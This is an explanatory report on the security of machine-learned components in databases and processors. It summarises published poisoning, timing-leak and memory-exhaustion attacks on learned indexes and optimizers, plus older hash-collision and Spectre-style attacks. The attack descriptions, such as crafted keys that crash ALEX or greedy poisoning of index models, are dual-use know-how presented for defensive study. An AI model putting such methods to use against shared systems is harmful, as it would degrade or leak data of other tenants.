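# Security review of machine-learned components in infrastructure software

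## What is a learned component, and how does it change a system's security?

Infrastructure software is software that other programs run on, such as databases, operating systems, storage, schedulers and network control. It makes many small internal decisions, such as where a database looks for a record, which item a full cache discards, and which job a scheduler runs next. For decades, programmers wrote fixed rules for these decisions. A learned component replaces or adjusts such a rule with a model fitted to data, usually to save time or memory. A learned system is infrastructure software that contains at least one learned component.

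The models are often small, in the simplest case a straight line, and users normally never see their output. In a learned system, the prediction only guides work that conventional code then completes, whereas a spam filter's prediction is itself the answer. A wrong prediction in a learned system therefore usually uses extra time or memory but doesn't change the answer. If a model points to the wrong place in a table, for example, the database searches nearby until it finds the record, and the user receives the correct record slightly later. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) describes a design in which a learned model makes the estimate and an auxiliary structure restores the guarantees that the model alone cannot give.

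In some systems, though, lateness is itself a failure. *LDOS*, an article published by SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, describes a plan by a team from four American universities for an operating system with learned policies. The team cautions that wrong decisions in the code that runs on every request can be hard to detect and catastrophic. To show how much timing can matter, the team gives the example of a robot on a conventional operating system whose navigation fails once the system starts to miss scheduling deadlines.

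### How a learned index works

An index lets a database find a record by its key without reading the whole table. The standard design is the B-tree, a tree of sorted pages. Kraska and colleagues give an example with 100 million records and 100 entries per page. Each page cuts the remaining range by a factor of 100, so a search reads four pages to find any record, whatever the keys are.

Their starting observation was that a B-tree already behaves like a model: it takes a key and predicts a region of a sorted array. Other functions from keys to positions could do the same job. If F(key) is the estimated share of stored keys that are no larger than the one the user wants, and N is the number of keys, then the record should lie near position

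p = F(key) × N.

Fitting the index means learning how the keys are distributed. With a million consecutive keys starting at 1,000,000, one multiplication and one addition give a record's exact position. Real data is less regular, so Kraska and colleagues stacked their models. The top model selects a model below it that covers a narrower range, and the lowest model predicts the position. A short search around the predicted position then finds the record.

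The researchers tried this to gain speed, but their first attempt, which used a general-purpose neural-network library, needed about 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction, compared with roughly 300 for a B-tree. Their small, specialized models were up to 70% faster than cache-optimized B-trees and used about a tenth of the memory on several real data sets. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) later compared three learned indexes with well-tuned conventional ones on four real data sets and confirmed that the learned ones can outperform them when the data sits in memory and does not change.

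A table with ten records shows why change is the difficulty. The keys are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and they sit in order at positions 0 to 9. The line

position = key/10 − 1

finds each of them exactly. Key 70, for instance, sits at position 6, and 70/10 − 1 = 6. The index needs no search and stores only two numbers.

Now someone inserts records with the keys 11, 12, 13 and 14. They belong between 10 and 20, so every key from 20 upward moves four places along. Key 100 now sits at position 13 while the old line still gives 9, and a search that starts at 9 has to cover the error of four positions. The obvious remedy is to refit the line. Least squares, the usual method, minimizes the sum of the squared errors and gives approximately

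position = 0.126 × key + 1.10.

| Key | True position | Old line | Refitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 9 | 5 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 13 | 9 | 13.7 |

The largest error falls from 4 positions to about 2.4, but it is now at key 10, which never moved and which the old line located exactly. After rounding to whole positions, the new line gives the correct position for only five of the fourteen keys. No straight line can pass through all fourteen points, because the position rises by one for each unit of key between 10 and 14 but by one for every ten units above 20. A second line for the crowded stretch would remove the errors but take more memory, and another cluster of insertions elsewhere would require a third.

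Kraska and colleagues offer two ways to keep lookups correct despite such errors. The index builder can run the model on every stored key and record its largest overestimate and underestimate. Lookups then search only the range set by those two errors, which is valid until the data changes. Alternatively, the database can use exponential search, which looks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on positions away from the prediction until it passes the key, then searches the range in between. Their original index did not support insertions, updates or deletions. This limitation prompted successors such as the design in *ALEX* (2019), which can accept new records.

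### How a learned query optimizer works

A database query states what the user wants but not how to compute it. The query optimizer chooses among possible plans, which may, for instance, use different methods of joining two tables. *Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020) reports that in PostgreSQL tests, switching off one join method made one query three times faster and another almost fifty times slower. The system it describes, also called Bao, learns which switches suit which query. When a query arrives, the conventional optimizer draws up one plan for each permitted combination of switches, and a neural network predicts how long each plan would take. Bao usually picks a plan that looks fast, but sometimes tries a less familiar one to gather more evidence. The database executes the plan, and Bao records the run time and periodically retrains the network on recent queries. Every permitted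 combination yields a plan with the correct result, so a bad choice can only make the query slower.

### When a component learns, and from whom

Bao trains online on the queries that users submit while the system is in service. With offline training, engineers fit a model to data collected beforehand, install it, and leave it unchanged until the next training run.

Many designs fall somewhere between these, including the best-documented production system. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, which adapts Bao's idea to SCOPE, Microsoft's internal system for very large data-processing jobs. More than 60% of SCOPE jobs recur, so past runs help predict future ones. Once a day, an offline pipeline reads the history of a day's jobs, and a model recommends at most one change to the optimizer's 256 rules for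 each type of recurring job. The pipeline recompiles the job with the change and drops the change if the estimated cost rises. It then test-runs a small number of the remaining candidates, and a second model rejects changes that seem likely to slow the job down. Although the optimizer's cost estimates are known to be unreliable, the first model learns from them because re-running even a small share of SCOPE's hundreds of thousands of daily jobs could take too much computing.

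The daily cycle gives engineers a delay and a place to inspect what the pipeline has learned. Users can still influence the model, because the jobs they submit one day shape the plans that later jobs of the same type receive.

A learned component's security depends on whose data it learns from as well as when it learns. Cloud systems typically serve several tenants, meaning users or customers who share the system and may not trust one another. A provider can fit a separate model for each tenant, so that each single-user component learns only from the tenant it serves. A shared component learns from several tenants' data or requests and serves them all, which gives it more to learn from and means the provider needs fewer models. Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Learned-Database Systems Security* that data leakage is inherent in a system where several parties share a learned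 component.

### What runs in production

Research has grown much faster than documented use. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 7,800 publications on AI for computing systems and reports a more than twenty-fold increase between 2017 and 2025, though its count also includes chip design and code generation. Kraska and colleagues call their index exploratory research, the Bao team calls its optimizer a prototype, and the learning-directed operating system is still a research programme.

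The paper on QO-Advisor is a first-hand account of a deployment by its operator. Most of the other evidence on deployments comes from two overviews. Tian (2025) wrote *Query Optimization in the Wild* while working at Microsoft, with first-hand knowledge of SQL Server but not of competitors' products. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) lists deployments from the research literature.

| System | What the component decides | Year of the account | Evidence |
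|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE (Microsoft) | Which optimizer rule to switch on or off for a recurring job | 2022 | Zhang and colleagues: operator's own paper; on by default |
| SQL Server (Microsoft) | How strongly to assume that query conditions correlate; how many processors a repeated query uses | 2025 | Tian: author works for the operator |
| BigQuery (Google) | How to arrange joins, from the history of earlier runs | 2025 | Tian: second-hand |
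| Redshift (Amazon) | Which query results to compute in advance and store | 2025 | Tian: second-hand |
| Databricks | How to collect and maintain statistics about tables | 2025 | Tian: second-hand |
| Flash caches in Google's data centres | Which items to admit | 2022 | Tan: second-hand |
| YouTube's content delivery network | Which items to evict | 2023 | Tan: second-hand |
| Virtual-machine placement | Which processors and memory within a server a virtual machine gets | 2026 | Tan: second-hand |

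Some of these entries are "learned" only in a loose sense. The SQL Server feature, for example, compares estimated with actual row counts and picks one of three assumptions for the next run. Tan also counts learned indexes as deployed but cites the exploratory paper by Kraska and colleagues, so the table omits these indexes. An attack on a published learned index does not necessarily work against a commercial database.

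The products that Tian describes keep the conventional optimizer and use machine learning to adjust it, which Tian calls the "pacemaker approach". Even so, industry "remains hesitant". Tian attributes this to the complexity of production systems, the difficulty of explaining and debugging models, the risk of slower queries when workloads change, and the cost of training and running the models. Tan gives a similar list for learned components in general and adds the scarcity of engineers who know both fields, but neither list includes security.

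### Added information flows and lost bounds

Learning changes a system's security in two ways, and the ten-key table shows both. Suppose tenant A owns the keys 10 to 100 and tenant B inserts 11 to 14. A's lookup of key 100 now takes longer, even though A has done nothing. After the refit, A's lookup of key 10 takes longer too. The model has created an information flow, a path by which one piece of data can influence another part of the system or its observable behaviour. Conventional systems also have such paths, since tenants share processors and caches and a B-tree reorganizes its pages as it grows. But a model condenses all its training data into a set of parameters and uses them to make predictions, so in principle any record or request can affect how the system handles any other.

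A learned component also usually lacks worst-case bounds, which are proven limits on the time or memory an operation can take, whatever the input. The B-tree above has such a bound, so nobody can pick a key that takes forty pages to find. Training minimizes a model's average error, and as Tan points out, it will make rare cases worse for a small gain in the common ones. Ordinary users seldom run into those rare cases, but an attacker can search for one and send it repeatedly.

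How much a system loses depends on the component. Exponential search keeps a lookup in a sorted array reasonably quick even when the prediction is useless, so a careful design can still bound lookup time. Memory use and insertions are harder to protect. Query optimizers offered few guarantees even before learned components. Tian cites a study in which every conventional system tested routinely made large errors in estimating how many rows a query would produce.

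These changes make three kinds of attack possible. An adversarial input is a request crafted to make an already trained model predict badly, such as a stream of lookups for key 10 after the refit. Data poisoning means supplying data or requests that the model will learn from, so that it later performs badly. B's four insertions would be a small example if B had chosen them for their effect on the line. Training-data leakage occurs when the system's observable behaviour reveals something about the data a model learned from. An attacker can cause this with a timing attack, which infers protected information from how long the attacker's own requests take. If A notices that key 100 has become slower to find, A can guess that somebody has inserted smaller keys. With fourteen records, the delay would be too small to distinguish from noise, but published attacks have extracted information about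 other users' keys from larger indexes.

Software teams follow an established secure-development process to find weaknesses before attackers do. It has four parts. In threat modelling, the team writes down what it wants to protect, from whom, what the attacker can do and which attacks are in scope. In design review, engineers check the planned architecture against this threat model while the design is still easy to change. In security testing, testers run the software on hostile inputs to try to break it. In vulnerability response, the team takes in reports of weaknesses, fixes them and tells users what to do. All four are easiest to apply to code whose behaviour is fixed at release, but a learned component's behaviour can change with data that arrives later, some of it from attackers.

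## What attacks on learned components have been demonstrated?

Researchers have attacked learned components to discover other users' database queries, infer the shape of other users' data, and crash a shared index. Schuster and colleagues ran the broadest set of experiments, first posted in 2022. They examined a wide range of published designs using a framework for finding the weaknesses that machine learning adds to a database, then built working attacks on three: Bao, ALEX and the PGM index.

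A database user never sees the model's predictions, so attacking a learned database is less direct than attacking a spam filter. Schuster and colleagues compare a shared model to a processor cache, which programs also share without trusting one another. One program cannot read another's data from the cache, but it can sometimes infer the other's activity by timing its own requests. An attacker on a learned database must likewise work through ordinary requests and their side effects.

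### Testing a guess about past queries in Bao

Because Bao retrains on recent queries, one user's query can change the plan Bao chooses when another user later sends the same or a similar query. The later query may then take a different amount of time.

An attacker can use this difference to test a guess. Suppose hospital staff share a database, and one of them wants to know whether a colleague has searched for a particular diagnosis. Ordinary staff cannot read the query log, but the employee can send queries and judge from how they run whether Bao has already learned from the suspected search.

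Schuster and colleagues built a working attack and found that the database leaked past queries, which they attribute to the use of machine learning. A difference in run time alone would not prove that machine learning caused the leak, because a database can leak past queries without any model. For instance, a database keeps recently read data in memory, so the same query often runs faster the second time.

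Confirming a suspected query is easier than recovering an unknown one. Bao would probably leak less about any single query if it retrained on many thousands of them, although an unusual and slow query might still stand out. The experiment is better evidence that the leak exists in Bao than of how much an attacker could learn from a busy server.

### Exhausting memory in ALEX

ALEX keeps its records in data nodes, which are sorted arrays with gaps left so that inserting a record rarely requires moving many others. Each data node has its own straight line for predicting where a record is, and internal nodes above it direct lookups to the right data node. When a data node fills up or its line fits badly, ALEX enlarges or splits the node.

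The attack exploits the way ALEX splits data nodes, which is to divide the key range in half. A B-tree instead splits a full page at its middle record, so each half receives half of the records, however the keys are spaced. Suppose an ALEX data node covers the keys from 0 to 1,024, but nearly all its records have fractional keys between 0 and 1. The first split produces a node for 0 to 512 that holds nearly all the records and a node for 512 to 1,024 that is almost empty. ALEX has to halve the range ten times before a boundary reaches 1.

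An internal node in ALEX holds a list of pointers to the nodes below it, and each pointer covers an equal share of the key range. If a crowded data node has only one pointer, ALEX must double the whole list before it can split the node, which adds pointers even for regions that hold almost no keys. If the keys are still crowded after the split, ALEX may have to double the list again, and thirty doublings turn one pointer into more than a billion. An attacker who is allowed to insert records can therefore make memory use grow exponentially by choosing keys that stay crowded however often ALEX divides their range.

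When Schuster and colleagues carried out the attack, this growth crashed the index within seconds. A crash makes the index unavailable to everyone who shares it.

Another study, *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* (2024), found more weaknesses of this type. Algorithmic complexity attacks push a program into its slowest or most memory-intensive case. One of the study's attacks also targets ALEX's internal nodes and causes an out-of-memory error with a few hundred malicious insertions. Another exploits the gaps in ALEX's data nodes to waste memory. The study considers attackers with full, partial and no knowledge of the index's internals. It traces the attacks to ALEX's rules for resizing nodes and retraining models, which have no worst-case guarantees.

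The same researchers then patched ALEX against the memory attacks, so that crowded data nodes could only expand, and attacked its speed instead. Their malicious keys widened the gap between the real distribution of keys and the straight lines in the data nodes. On a server with 384 GB of memory, they loaded 10 million keys, ran 10 million requests, and sent the malicious insertions in ten batches. The patched ALEX's average throughput (requests completed per second) fell by a factor of between 31 and 1,641, depending on the size of the batches and the number of malicious keys.

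One of the data sets came from YCSB, a standard benchmark for data stores, and its keys lie almost on a straight line. ALEX saves space on such regular keys because it needs few data nodes for them. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* explains that having few nodes also helped the attacker, who wasted fewer insertions and had a better chance of triggering a very resource-intensive expansion.

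### Inferring other users' data from the PGM-index

The PGM-index has worst-case bounds that ALEX lacks. Its operator sets a maximum error, ε, and the index covers the keys with the fewest straight segments that keep every prediction within ε positions of the key's true position. For example, if ε is 1, the keys 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 need one segment. Adding the keys 11, 12, 13 and 14 raises that to two, because even the best single line would miss some keys by about 1.8 positions.

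The number of segments therefore depends on the keys of everyone who uses the index. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, give the cost for an index with m segments:

memory = O(m), lookup time = O(log m + log ε).

The O means that lookup time grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. A larger index also causes more cache misses, which slow lookups further. A tenant with perfectly regular keys may wait longer because another tenant's keys are irregular.

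Schuster and colleagues used this dependence in a timing attack. The attacker looks up only its own keys, but the latency of those lookups varies with the distribution of other users' keys. A B-tree should leak much less through timing, because its depth depends mainly on how many keys it holds and very little on their spacing.

This attack reveals the general shape of the other users' data, not individual records. That shape can still be sensitive. For example, if the keys are the times of customers' orders, their spacing shows when a competitor is busy. The PGM-index's worst-case bounds do not prevent the leak, because they limit how long a lookup can take, but lookup times can still vary below that limit. An attacker on another machine would have to separate this variation from network delays.

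### Poisoning an index before it is built

In the ALEX attacks above, the attacker inserts keys while the index is in service. Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020), in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*, studied an attacker who acts earlier, by adding keys to the data from which the operator builds the index. This was the first study of data poisoning against learned indexes. They targeted the stacked design of Kraska and colleagues, which does not change once built.

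An attacker who can add keys to an index is plausible wherever the index holds data from many contributors. Kornaropoulos and colleagues mention medical data that patients volunteer, and security databases where any user can submit signs of an attack. They assume the attacker knows all the legitimate keys and can add up to 20% more. In practice, few attackers would know every key, but the researchers argue that one who knows the rough distribution could prepare the attack on substitute data.

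An attacker poisoning an index chooses only the key to insert, whereas one poisoning an ordinary regression can choose both coordinates of a false data point. The keys already present determine the new key's position. However, a single insertion also raises the position of every larger key by one, as in the ten-key table, and so changes many of the points the line must fit.

The attack adds one key at a time and always picks the key that increases the error most. The measure of error is the mean squared error,

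E = (1/m) × Σ (w × key + b − position)²,

where m is the number of keys, w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, and the sum runs over all the keys. For a single line, Kornaropoulos and colleagues raised this error by up to 100 times. They also attacked the complete two-stage index, on artificial keys and on real data that included the salaries of public employees in Dade County, Florida. According to the paper's introduction, the error of the whole index rose by up to 300 times and that of one second-stage model by up to 3,000 times. (The abstract gives 3,000 for both.)

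These experiments did not establish whether a stronger attack was possible. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) proves that the earlier method finds the most damaging key if the attacker may add only one. If the attacker may add two or more, choosing the most damaging key at each step does not always produce the most damaging combination.

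One of their examples has seven keys: 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. Fitting a line to positions 1 to 7 and applying the formula gives these errors:

| Keys added | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.128 |
| 12, the worst single key | 0.298 |
| 12, then 10, choosing one key at a time | 0.560 |
| 37 and 38, the worst pair | 0.602 |

Key 12 does the most damage alone, so the step-by-step method picks it first and misses the more damaging pair at the other end. The attacker usually loses little this way. In 3,000 small cases where Sato and colleagues could compute the largest possible error, the step-by-step method always caused at least 93.3% of it. They also derived an upper bound on the error that any choice of a given number of keys could cause. In another 3,000 cases, this bound was on average only 3% above the error from the step-by-step method, and never more than 25% above it.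 For a single line, the damage that Kornaropoulos and colleagues found is therefore probably close to the worst possible.

### Why the measured damage differs so much

A large prediction error does not necessarily make lookups slow. Kornaropoulos and colleagues could not measure lookup times in the original design, because Kraska and colleagues had not published their optimized code. They therefore measured errors and distances in memory.

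A hundredfold increase in mean squared error means that a typical prediction lands about ten times as far from the record, since the square root of 100 is 10. If the database then checks the neighbouring records one by one, it reads about ten times as many, which matches the paper's figure of up to ten times as many memory locations. Exponential search slows down much less, because finding a record ten times as far away takes only three or four more steps outward and about as many more to narrow the range.

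ALEX, a learned index that uses exponential search, has performed well in tests where malicious keys are added before the index is built. Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, cites a 2022 study in which Bachfischer and colleagues tested several learned indexes and found ALEX little affected by some poisoning strategies. Jue notes that the earlier study used fairly small, synthetic data sets, and repeated the test with up to 100,000 keys from each of four data sets, adding malicious keys equal to as much as 20% of the original number.

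Lookups in the poisoned ALEX index took between 0.855 and 1.029 times as long as in the clean one, and Jue attributes most of the variation to measurement noise. ALEX divides its keys among many data nodes and fits a separate line to each, so a bad fit in one region has little effect elsewhere.

Jue then inserted malicious keys in batches while the index was running and timed lookups of the original keys after each batch. These lookups became up to 2.8 times slower and often stayed slow as the attack went on. In this test, ALEX's own maintenance caused the slowdown. The insertions made some nodes denser and triggered expansions and splits, which gradually changed the structure that every lookup passed through.

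In one version of the attack, the attacker could see the index's internal structure and targeted its most crowded part. In another, the attacker could see nothing and inserted random keys. By the end, the random insertions had often done as much damage as the targeted ones. Jue takes this as evidence that an unsophisticated attacker can succeed. The result also suggests that some of the slowdown may come from adding so many keys, whoever chooses them. Similarly, Jue notes that some of the damage attributed to attacks in earlier work may reflect the model's ordinary sensitivity to the distribution of its data. A control run that inserts real keys can help separate the two causes.

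The effect also varied by data set and was consistently weakest on Facebook user identifiers. Most of the keys inserted there fell within a narrow stretch of the sorted order and disturbed only a small part of the index, although they looked well spread when Jue plotted their numerical values. On the two data sets with the largest slowdowns, the insertions reached most of the sorted order.

Both experiments attacked ALEX in service, but they measured different things, which helps explain why one found a slowdown of 2.8 times and the other a loss of throughput of up to 1,641 times. Jue timed only lookups, after each batch of insertions had finished, and names the omission of insertion time as a limitation. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* measured throughput under a workload that included insertions, so its results could include the time ALEX spent expanding nodes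 and retraining models. Its experiment also started with 10 million keys, whereas Jue's used at most about a million. The paper's largest reported losses are for a modified ALEX. Users of a live system would experience delays in both lookups and insertions.

An attack designed for one index may also fail against another. Long runs of consecutive keys work against ALEX, but a single segment of the PGM-index can usually cover them, because consecutive keys lie on a straight line. Sato and colleagues therefore designed a different attack that forces the PGM-index to end its segments early. In their illustration, with ε set to 1, adding two keys raises the number of segments from one to three.

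In experiments by Sato and colleagues, adding 10% more keys increased the number of segments, and with it the size of the index, by up to 120 times. A conventional B+-tree, a common form of B-tree, would grow roughly in proportion to the added keys. They calculated that even the best choice of the same number of keys would produce at most 1.92 times as many segments as their attack did. The attack also enlarged other indexes built from straight segments.

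The PGM-index's proven worst case is no worse than a B+-tree's, and operators choose it because it normally performs far better. Sato and colleagues point out that the attack can remove this advantage without violating any of the index's formal guarantees. The attack mainly increases memory use. Lookup time depends on the logarithm of the number of segments, and multiplying that number by 120 adds only about 7 to its base-2 logarithm, although the larger index may also cause more cache misses.

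The studies therefore use different attackers and different measures, and their multiples do not rank the indexes by safety:

| Study and target | What the attacker knows | When the keys arrive | Measure | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kornaropoulos and colleagues: stacked index | All keys and the model | Before building | Prediction error | 300 times, whole index |
| Jue: ALEX | All keys | Before building | Lookup time | 1.03 times |
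| Jue: ALEX | Nothing, or the internal structure | In service | Lookup time | 2.8 times |
| *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*: patched ALEX | Varies by experiment | In service | Throughput | 1,641 times |
| Sato and colleagues: PGM-index | All keys and ε | Before building | Index size | 120 times |

### Attacks on other learned components

Attackers can poison learned cardinality estimators as well as learned indexes. A cardinality estimator predicts how many rows each part of a query will produce, and the query optimizer uses these predictions to choose a plan. Some learned estimators train on past queries and their true row counts, so a user can influence them just by running queries.

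*PACE* (2024) describes a poisoning attack on a database's learned estimators. Because an operator might notice a burst of strange queries and keep them out of the training data, the researchers trained the program that generates the poisoning queries together with an anomaly detector, so that the queries would resemble the database's normal workload. The attack made the estimators 178 times less accurate and reduced the database's overall performance by a factor of ten.

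These two figures differ because the optimizer uses the estimates only to compare plans, so an estimate can be badly wrong without changing which plan it chooses. When the error does change the choice, performance can drop sharply. Many learned components have a similar gap between the model's error and its effect on the system. The tenfold loss in *PACE* is the better guide to what users would notice, because it is measured on the whole database and not just the model.

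Sato and colleagues list published attacks on several other learned components. Some attacks poison learned Bloom filters, and others extract information from them through side effects. A Bloom filter is a compact structure that lets a database skip searches for records that are certainly absent. The list also includes attacks on learned sketches, which keep approximate counts of items in a data stream, and on learned index advisors, which recommend indexes for a database to build.

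### How close the targets are to production systems

The attacks on indexes and on Bao targeted research designs, not commercial services. Bao works with PostgreSQL, which is widely used in production, but Bao is not part of it. ALEX is research code, and Kornaropoulos and colleagues evaluated a published design with measures that do not depend on any implementation.

Of these targets, the PGM-index is the closest to production use. Sato and colleagues report that high-performance databases and search engines have begun to adopt it. Whether the attacks would work there depends on how each product uses the index. The timing attack requires an index that several tenants share, and the poisoning attack requires an attacker who can add keys to the data and knows or can estimate others' keys.

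The result for Bao is harder to apply to QO-Advisor, Microsoft's production system, because QO-Advisor learns in a daily cycle and checks its changes before they take effect. An attacker would have to influence a day's jobs, get a change through these checks, and then detect its effect on later jobs of the same type. The experiments on Bao did not test that sequence, so they do not show whether QO-Advisor leaks information.

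## Have such weaknesses been exploited outside the laboratory?

The attacks on Bao, ALEX and the PGM-index were experiments that researchers ran on their own machines. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched for real attacks on machine learning in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial input. Their search covered AI in general and ended by early 2023. It looked at inputs that fool a model, so it has little bearing on data poisoning or on leaks from a shared database.

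An attack on a learned component might never appear in such a collection. The operator of a crashed index would see an out-of-memory error and probably suspect a bug or heavy load. A timing attack would leave only ordinary queries in the logs.

Vulnerability catalogues have a similar limitation because they sort flaws by type of weakness. The flaws in ALEX would fit the type "inefficient algorithmic complexity", which covers algorithms whose worst case an attacker can trigger. CIRCL's *Inefficient Algorithmic Complexity*, a page in the catalogue of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 216 vulnerabilities of this type. The definition does not distinguish learned components from conventional code, so we cannot tell from the count how many of these flaws, if any, involve a model.

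Older components have a longer public record. Like many learned components, hash tables are fast on average but slow in the worst case. Processor caches and branch predictors adapt to the programs that use them. In the 2022 version of their study, Schuster and colleagues describe both as learned systems that predate modern machine learning, and argue that it is no coincidence that they have attracted so many timing attacks.

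### Hash-collision attacks, 2003 to 2016

A hash table applies a formula, the hash function, to each key and uses the result to choose one of many buckets. Keys normally spread across the buckets, and each bucket holds only a few records. If every key falls into the same bucket, the program has to compare each new key with all the earlier ones. Inserting n keys then takes

n(n − 1)/2

comparisons, which is about four billion for 90,000 keys.

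Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that an attacker can cause this deliberately. The attacker must know the hash function, be able to supply or predict the keys, and get enough of them to the victim.

To attack the programming language Perl, researchers searched for short strings that leave the hash function's internal state at zero, where it started. They found 46. Any sequence of these strings also ends at zero, so joining them in threes gave 46³ = 97,336 colliding keys. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds, nearly two hours, to insert about 90,000 of them. It took less than two seconds to insert keys that collide only in a different version of Perl.

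They also attacked Bro, an intrusion detection system that companies and universities used to monitor their networks. On the test machine, Bro normally handled about 1,200 connection requests a second, but it could handle only 24 attack packets a second. A stream of 16 kilobits a second, slower than a dial-up modem, made it drop 71% of its traffic.

Attacks of this kind affected other programs less. Squid, a web cache, took 14.57 minutes instead of 10.55 to process some 143,000 requests. Dan Bernstein's DNS cache stopped any search after 100 entries, a limit that Crosby and Wallach presume he added to guard against such attacks.

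The repair was older than the attack. Universal hashing, which dates from 1979, uses a large family of hash functions. The program picks one at random when it starts and keeps the choice secret. For any two different keys x and y, the family guarantees that

Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≤ ε,

where ε is small. If ε is one divided by the number of buckets, then 90,000 keys in 131,072 buckets give each key an average of about 0.7 collisions. An attacker who doesn't know which function the program picked cannot choose keys that do worse. The cost was moderate. In a benchmark with 6 MB of data, one universal hash function processed 33 MB a second, compared with 50 MB for the simplest unprotected function. Crosby and Wallach noted that textbooks already recommended universal hashing for hostile environments, but that programmers did not usually follow the advice.

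Some developers did respond to the early warnings. Perl randomized its hash function in 2003, according to *Hash table collisions CPU usage DoS* (Hoger, 2011), an entry in the bug tracker of the Linux company Red Hat. That May, *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks and the Linux Networking Code* (Weimer, 2003) described a similar attack on the table in which Linux stored routing decisions. Crosby and Wallach report Weimer's finding that 400 packets a second could overload a server with four processors.

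Many other languages remained exposed until December 2011, when Julian Wälde and Alexander Klink presented collision attacks on several web programming languages at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. Web applications often put the fields of a submitted form into a hash table, so a request crafted to cause collisions could occupy a processor completely. oCERT (2011), a group that coordinated security reports for open-source software, blamed the combination of predictable collisions and the lack of limits on the number of fields. The attacker did not need an account, according to *Hash table implementations vulnerable to algorithmic complexity attacks* (2011) by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports.

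oCERT had received the report on 25 September, and the reporters asked it to keep the flaw secret until 27 December. In a mailing-list exchange that Solar Designer (2012), a security developer who uses that name, quotes, Andrea Barisani of oCERT explained that many people had complained about a disclosure during the Christmas holidays. oCERT had tried to negotiate an earlier date, but under its policy the reporters' preference prevailed.

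CERT/CC notified vendors on 1 November and published its note on 28 December. By then, Ruby 1.8.7 and JRuby had updates that randomized the hash function. US-CERT's *Multiple Programming Language Implementations Vulnerable to Hash Table Collision Attacks* (2011), an alert from the American government's computer emergency team, also lists an update for Microsoft's .NET Framework. These vendors released their updates about three months after the private report and eight years after the attack was first published.

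Further repairs followed. In November 2012, *Multiple Implementations Denial-of-Service via MurmurHash Algorithm Collision* (Barisani, 2012) reported predictable collisions in MurmurHash, another family of hash functions that several programming languages used. CERT/CC was still sending Oracle new information about Java 8 in February 2016.

The patches confirm that the weakness existed in widely used software, but not that criminals exploited it. Vendors released the patches without waiting for proof of exploitation.

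### How caches and branch predictors leak

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose an attacker's program shares a cache with another program. The attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the other program run, and then times how long it takes to read that data again. Slow reads show which entries the other program displaced. If that program chooses memory addresses according to a secret key, the pattern of slow reads reveals something about the key.

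A branch predictor predicts which instructions a program will run next, based on what happened at earlier branches (points where a program can continue in more than one way). The processor starts running those instructions early and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Discarding them restores the program's state but leaves traces in the cache. On processors without adequate isolation, an attacker can train the predictor with their own branches so that the processor briefly runs the wrong code at a victim's branch. If that code reads a secret and uses it as an address, the attacker can recover the secret by timing cache accesses.

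This attack is one form of Spectre, a group of attacks on processors' predictions. It combines two of the weaknesses in learned components, because the attacker first influences what the predictor learns and then extracts information from the result. Intel's *Hardware Features and Behavior Related to Speculative Execution* (2026) describes the isolation Intel has since added. On processors with the stronger protections, for example, ordinary programs cannot control certain predictions in the operating system's kernel, and an operating system can issue a command that stops earlier activity from influencing later predictions.

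### Two vendors' accounts of their own predictors

In March 2021, AMD's *Predictive Store Forwarding* announced a security analysis of a new predictor in the company's Zen 3 processors. Programs often write a value to memory and read it back soon after. The predictor learns which write and read instructions tend to use the same address. When such a pair runs again, the predictor passes the written value to the read before the processor has checked that the addresses match.

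In an updated edition of the analysis, AMD (2023) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A program has a small table of zeros. It writes 4,096 into entry 0, reads entry i, multiplies the result by i, and uses the product as a position in a large array.

| i | Value the program should read | Correct position | Position after a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 × 0 = 0 | None: the addresses match |
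| 1 | 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 4,096 × 1 = 4,096 |

The program should therefore use only position 0. But if it runs many times with i = 0, the predictor learns to pass 4,096 to the read. On the next run with i = 1, the processor may briefly load position 4,096 before it detects the mistake. Someone who later times an access to that position can tell that it was loaded.

According to the analysis, the predictor learns only within one context, roughly one program at one privilege level, and the processor erases what the predictor has learned at every system call or switch to another program. Threads that share a processor core have separate predictions. The main remaining risk is in programs that run untrusted code inside a software sandbox, such as web browsers. The predictor identifies instructions by only part of their address, so code in the sandbox can train an entry that also affects an instruction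 outside it. For example, AMD says a bad prediction could bypass a safety check that limits an array position.

AMD advises developers to isolate untrusted code in separate address spaces, which the hardware enforces, and provides a setting that turns the predictor off. It still recommends leaving the predictor on, because it considers the risk low for most applications and knows of no vulnerable code. Turning it off seems to reduce performance only slightly. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Zen 3 CPUs Are Susceptible To Spectre-Like Vulnerability* reports that preliminary tests by the Linux publication Phoronix found an average performance loss of less than half a percent over 100 tests.

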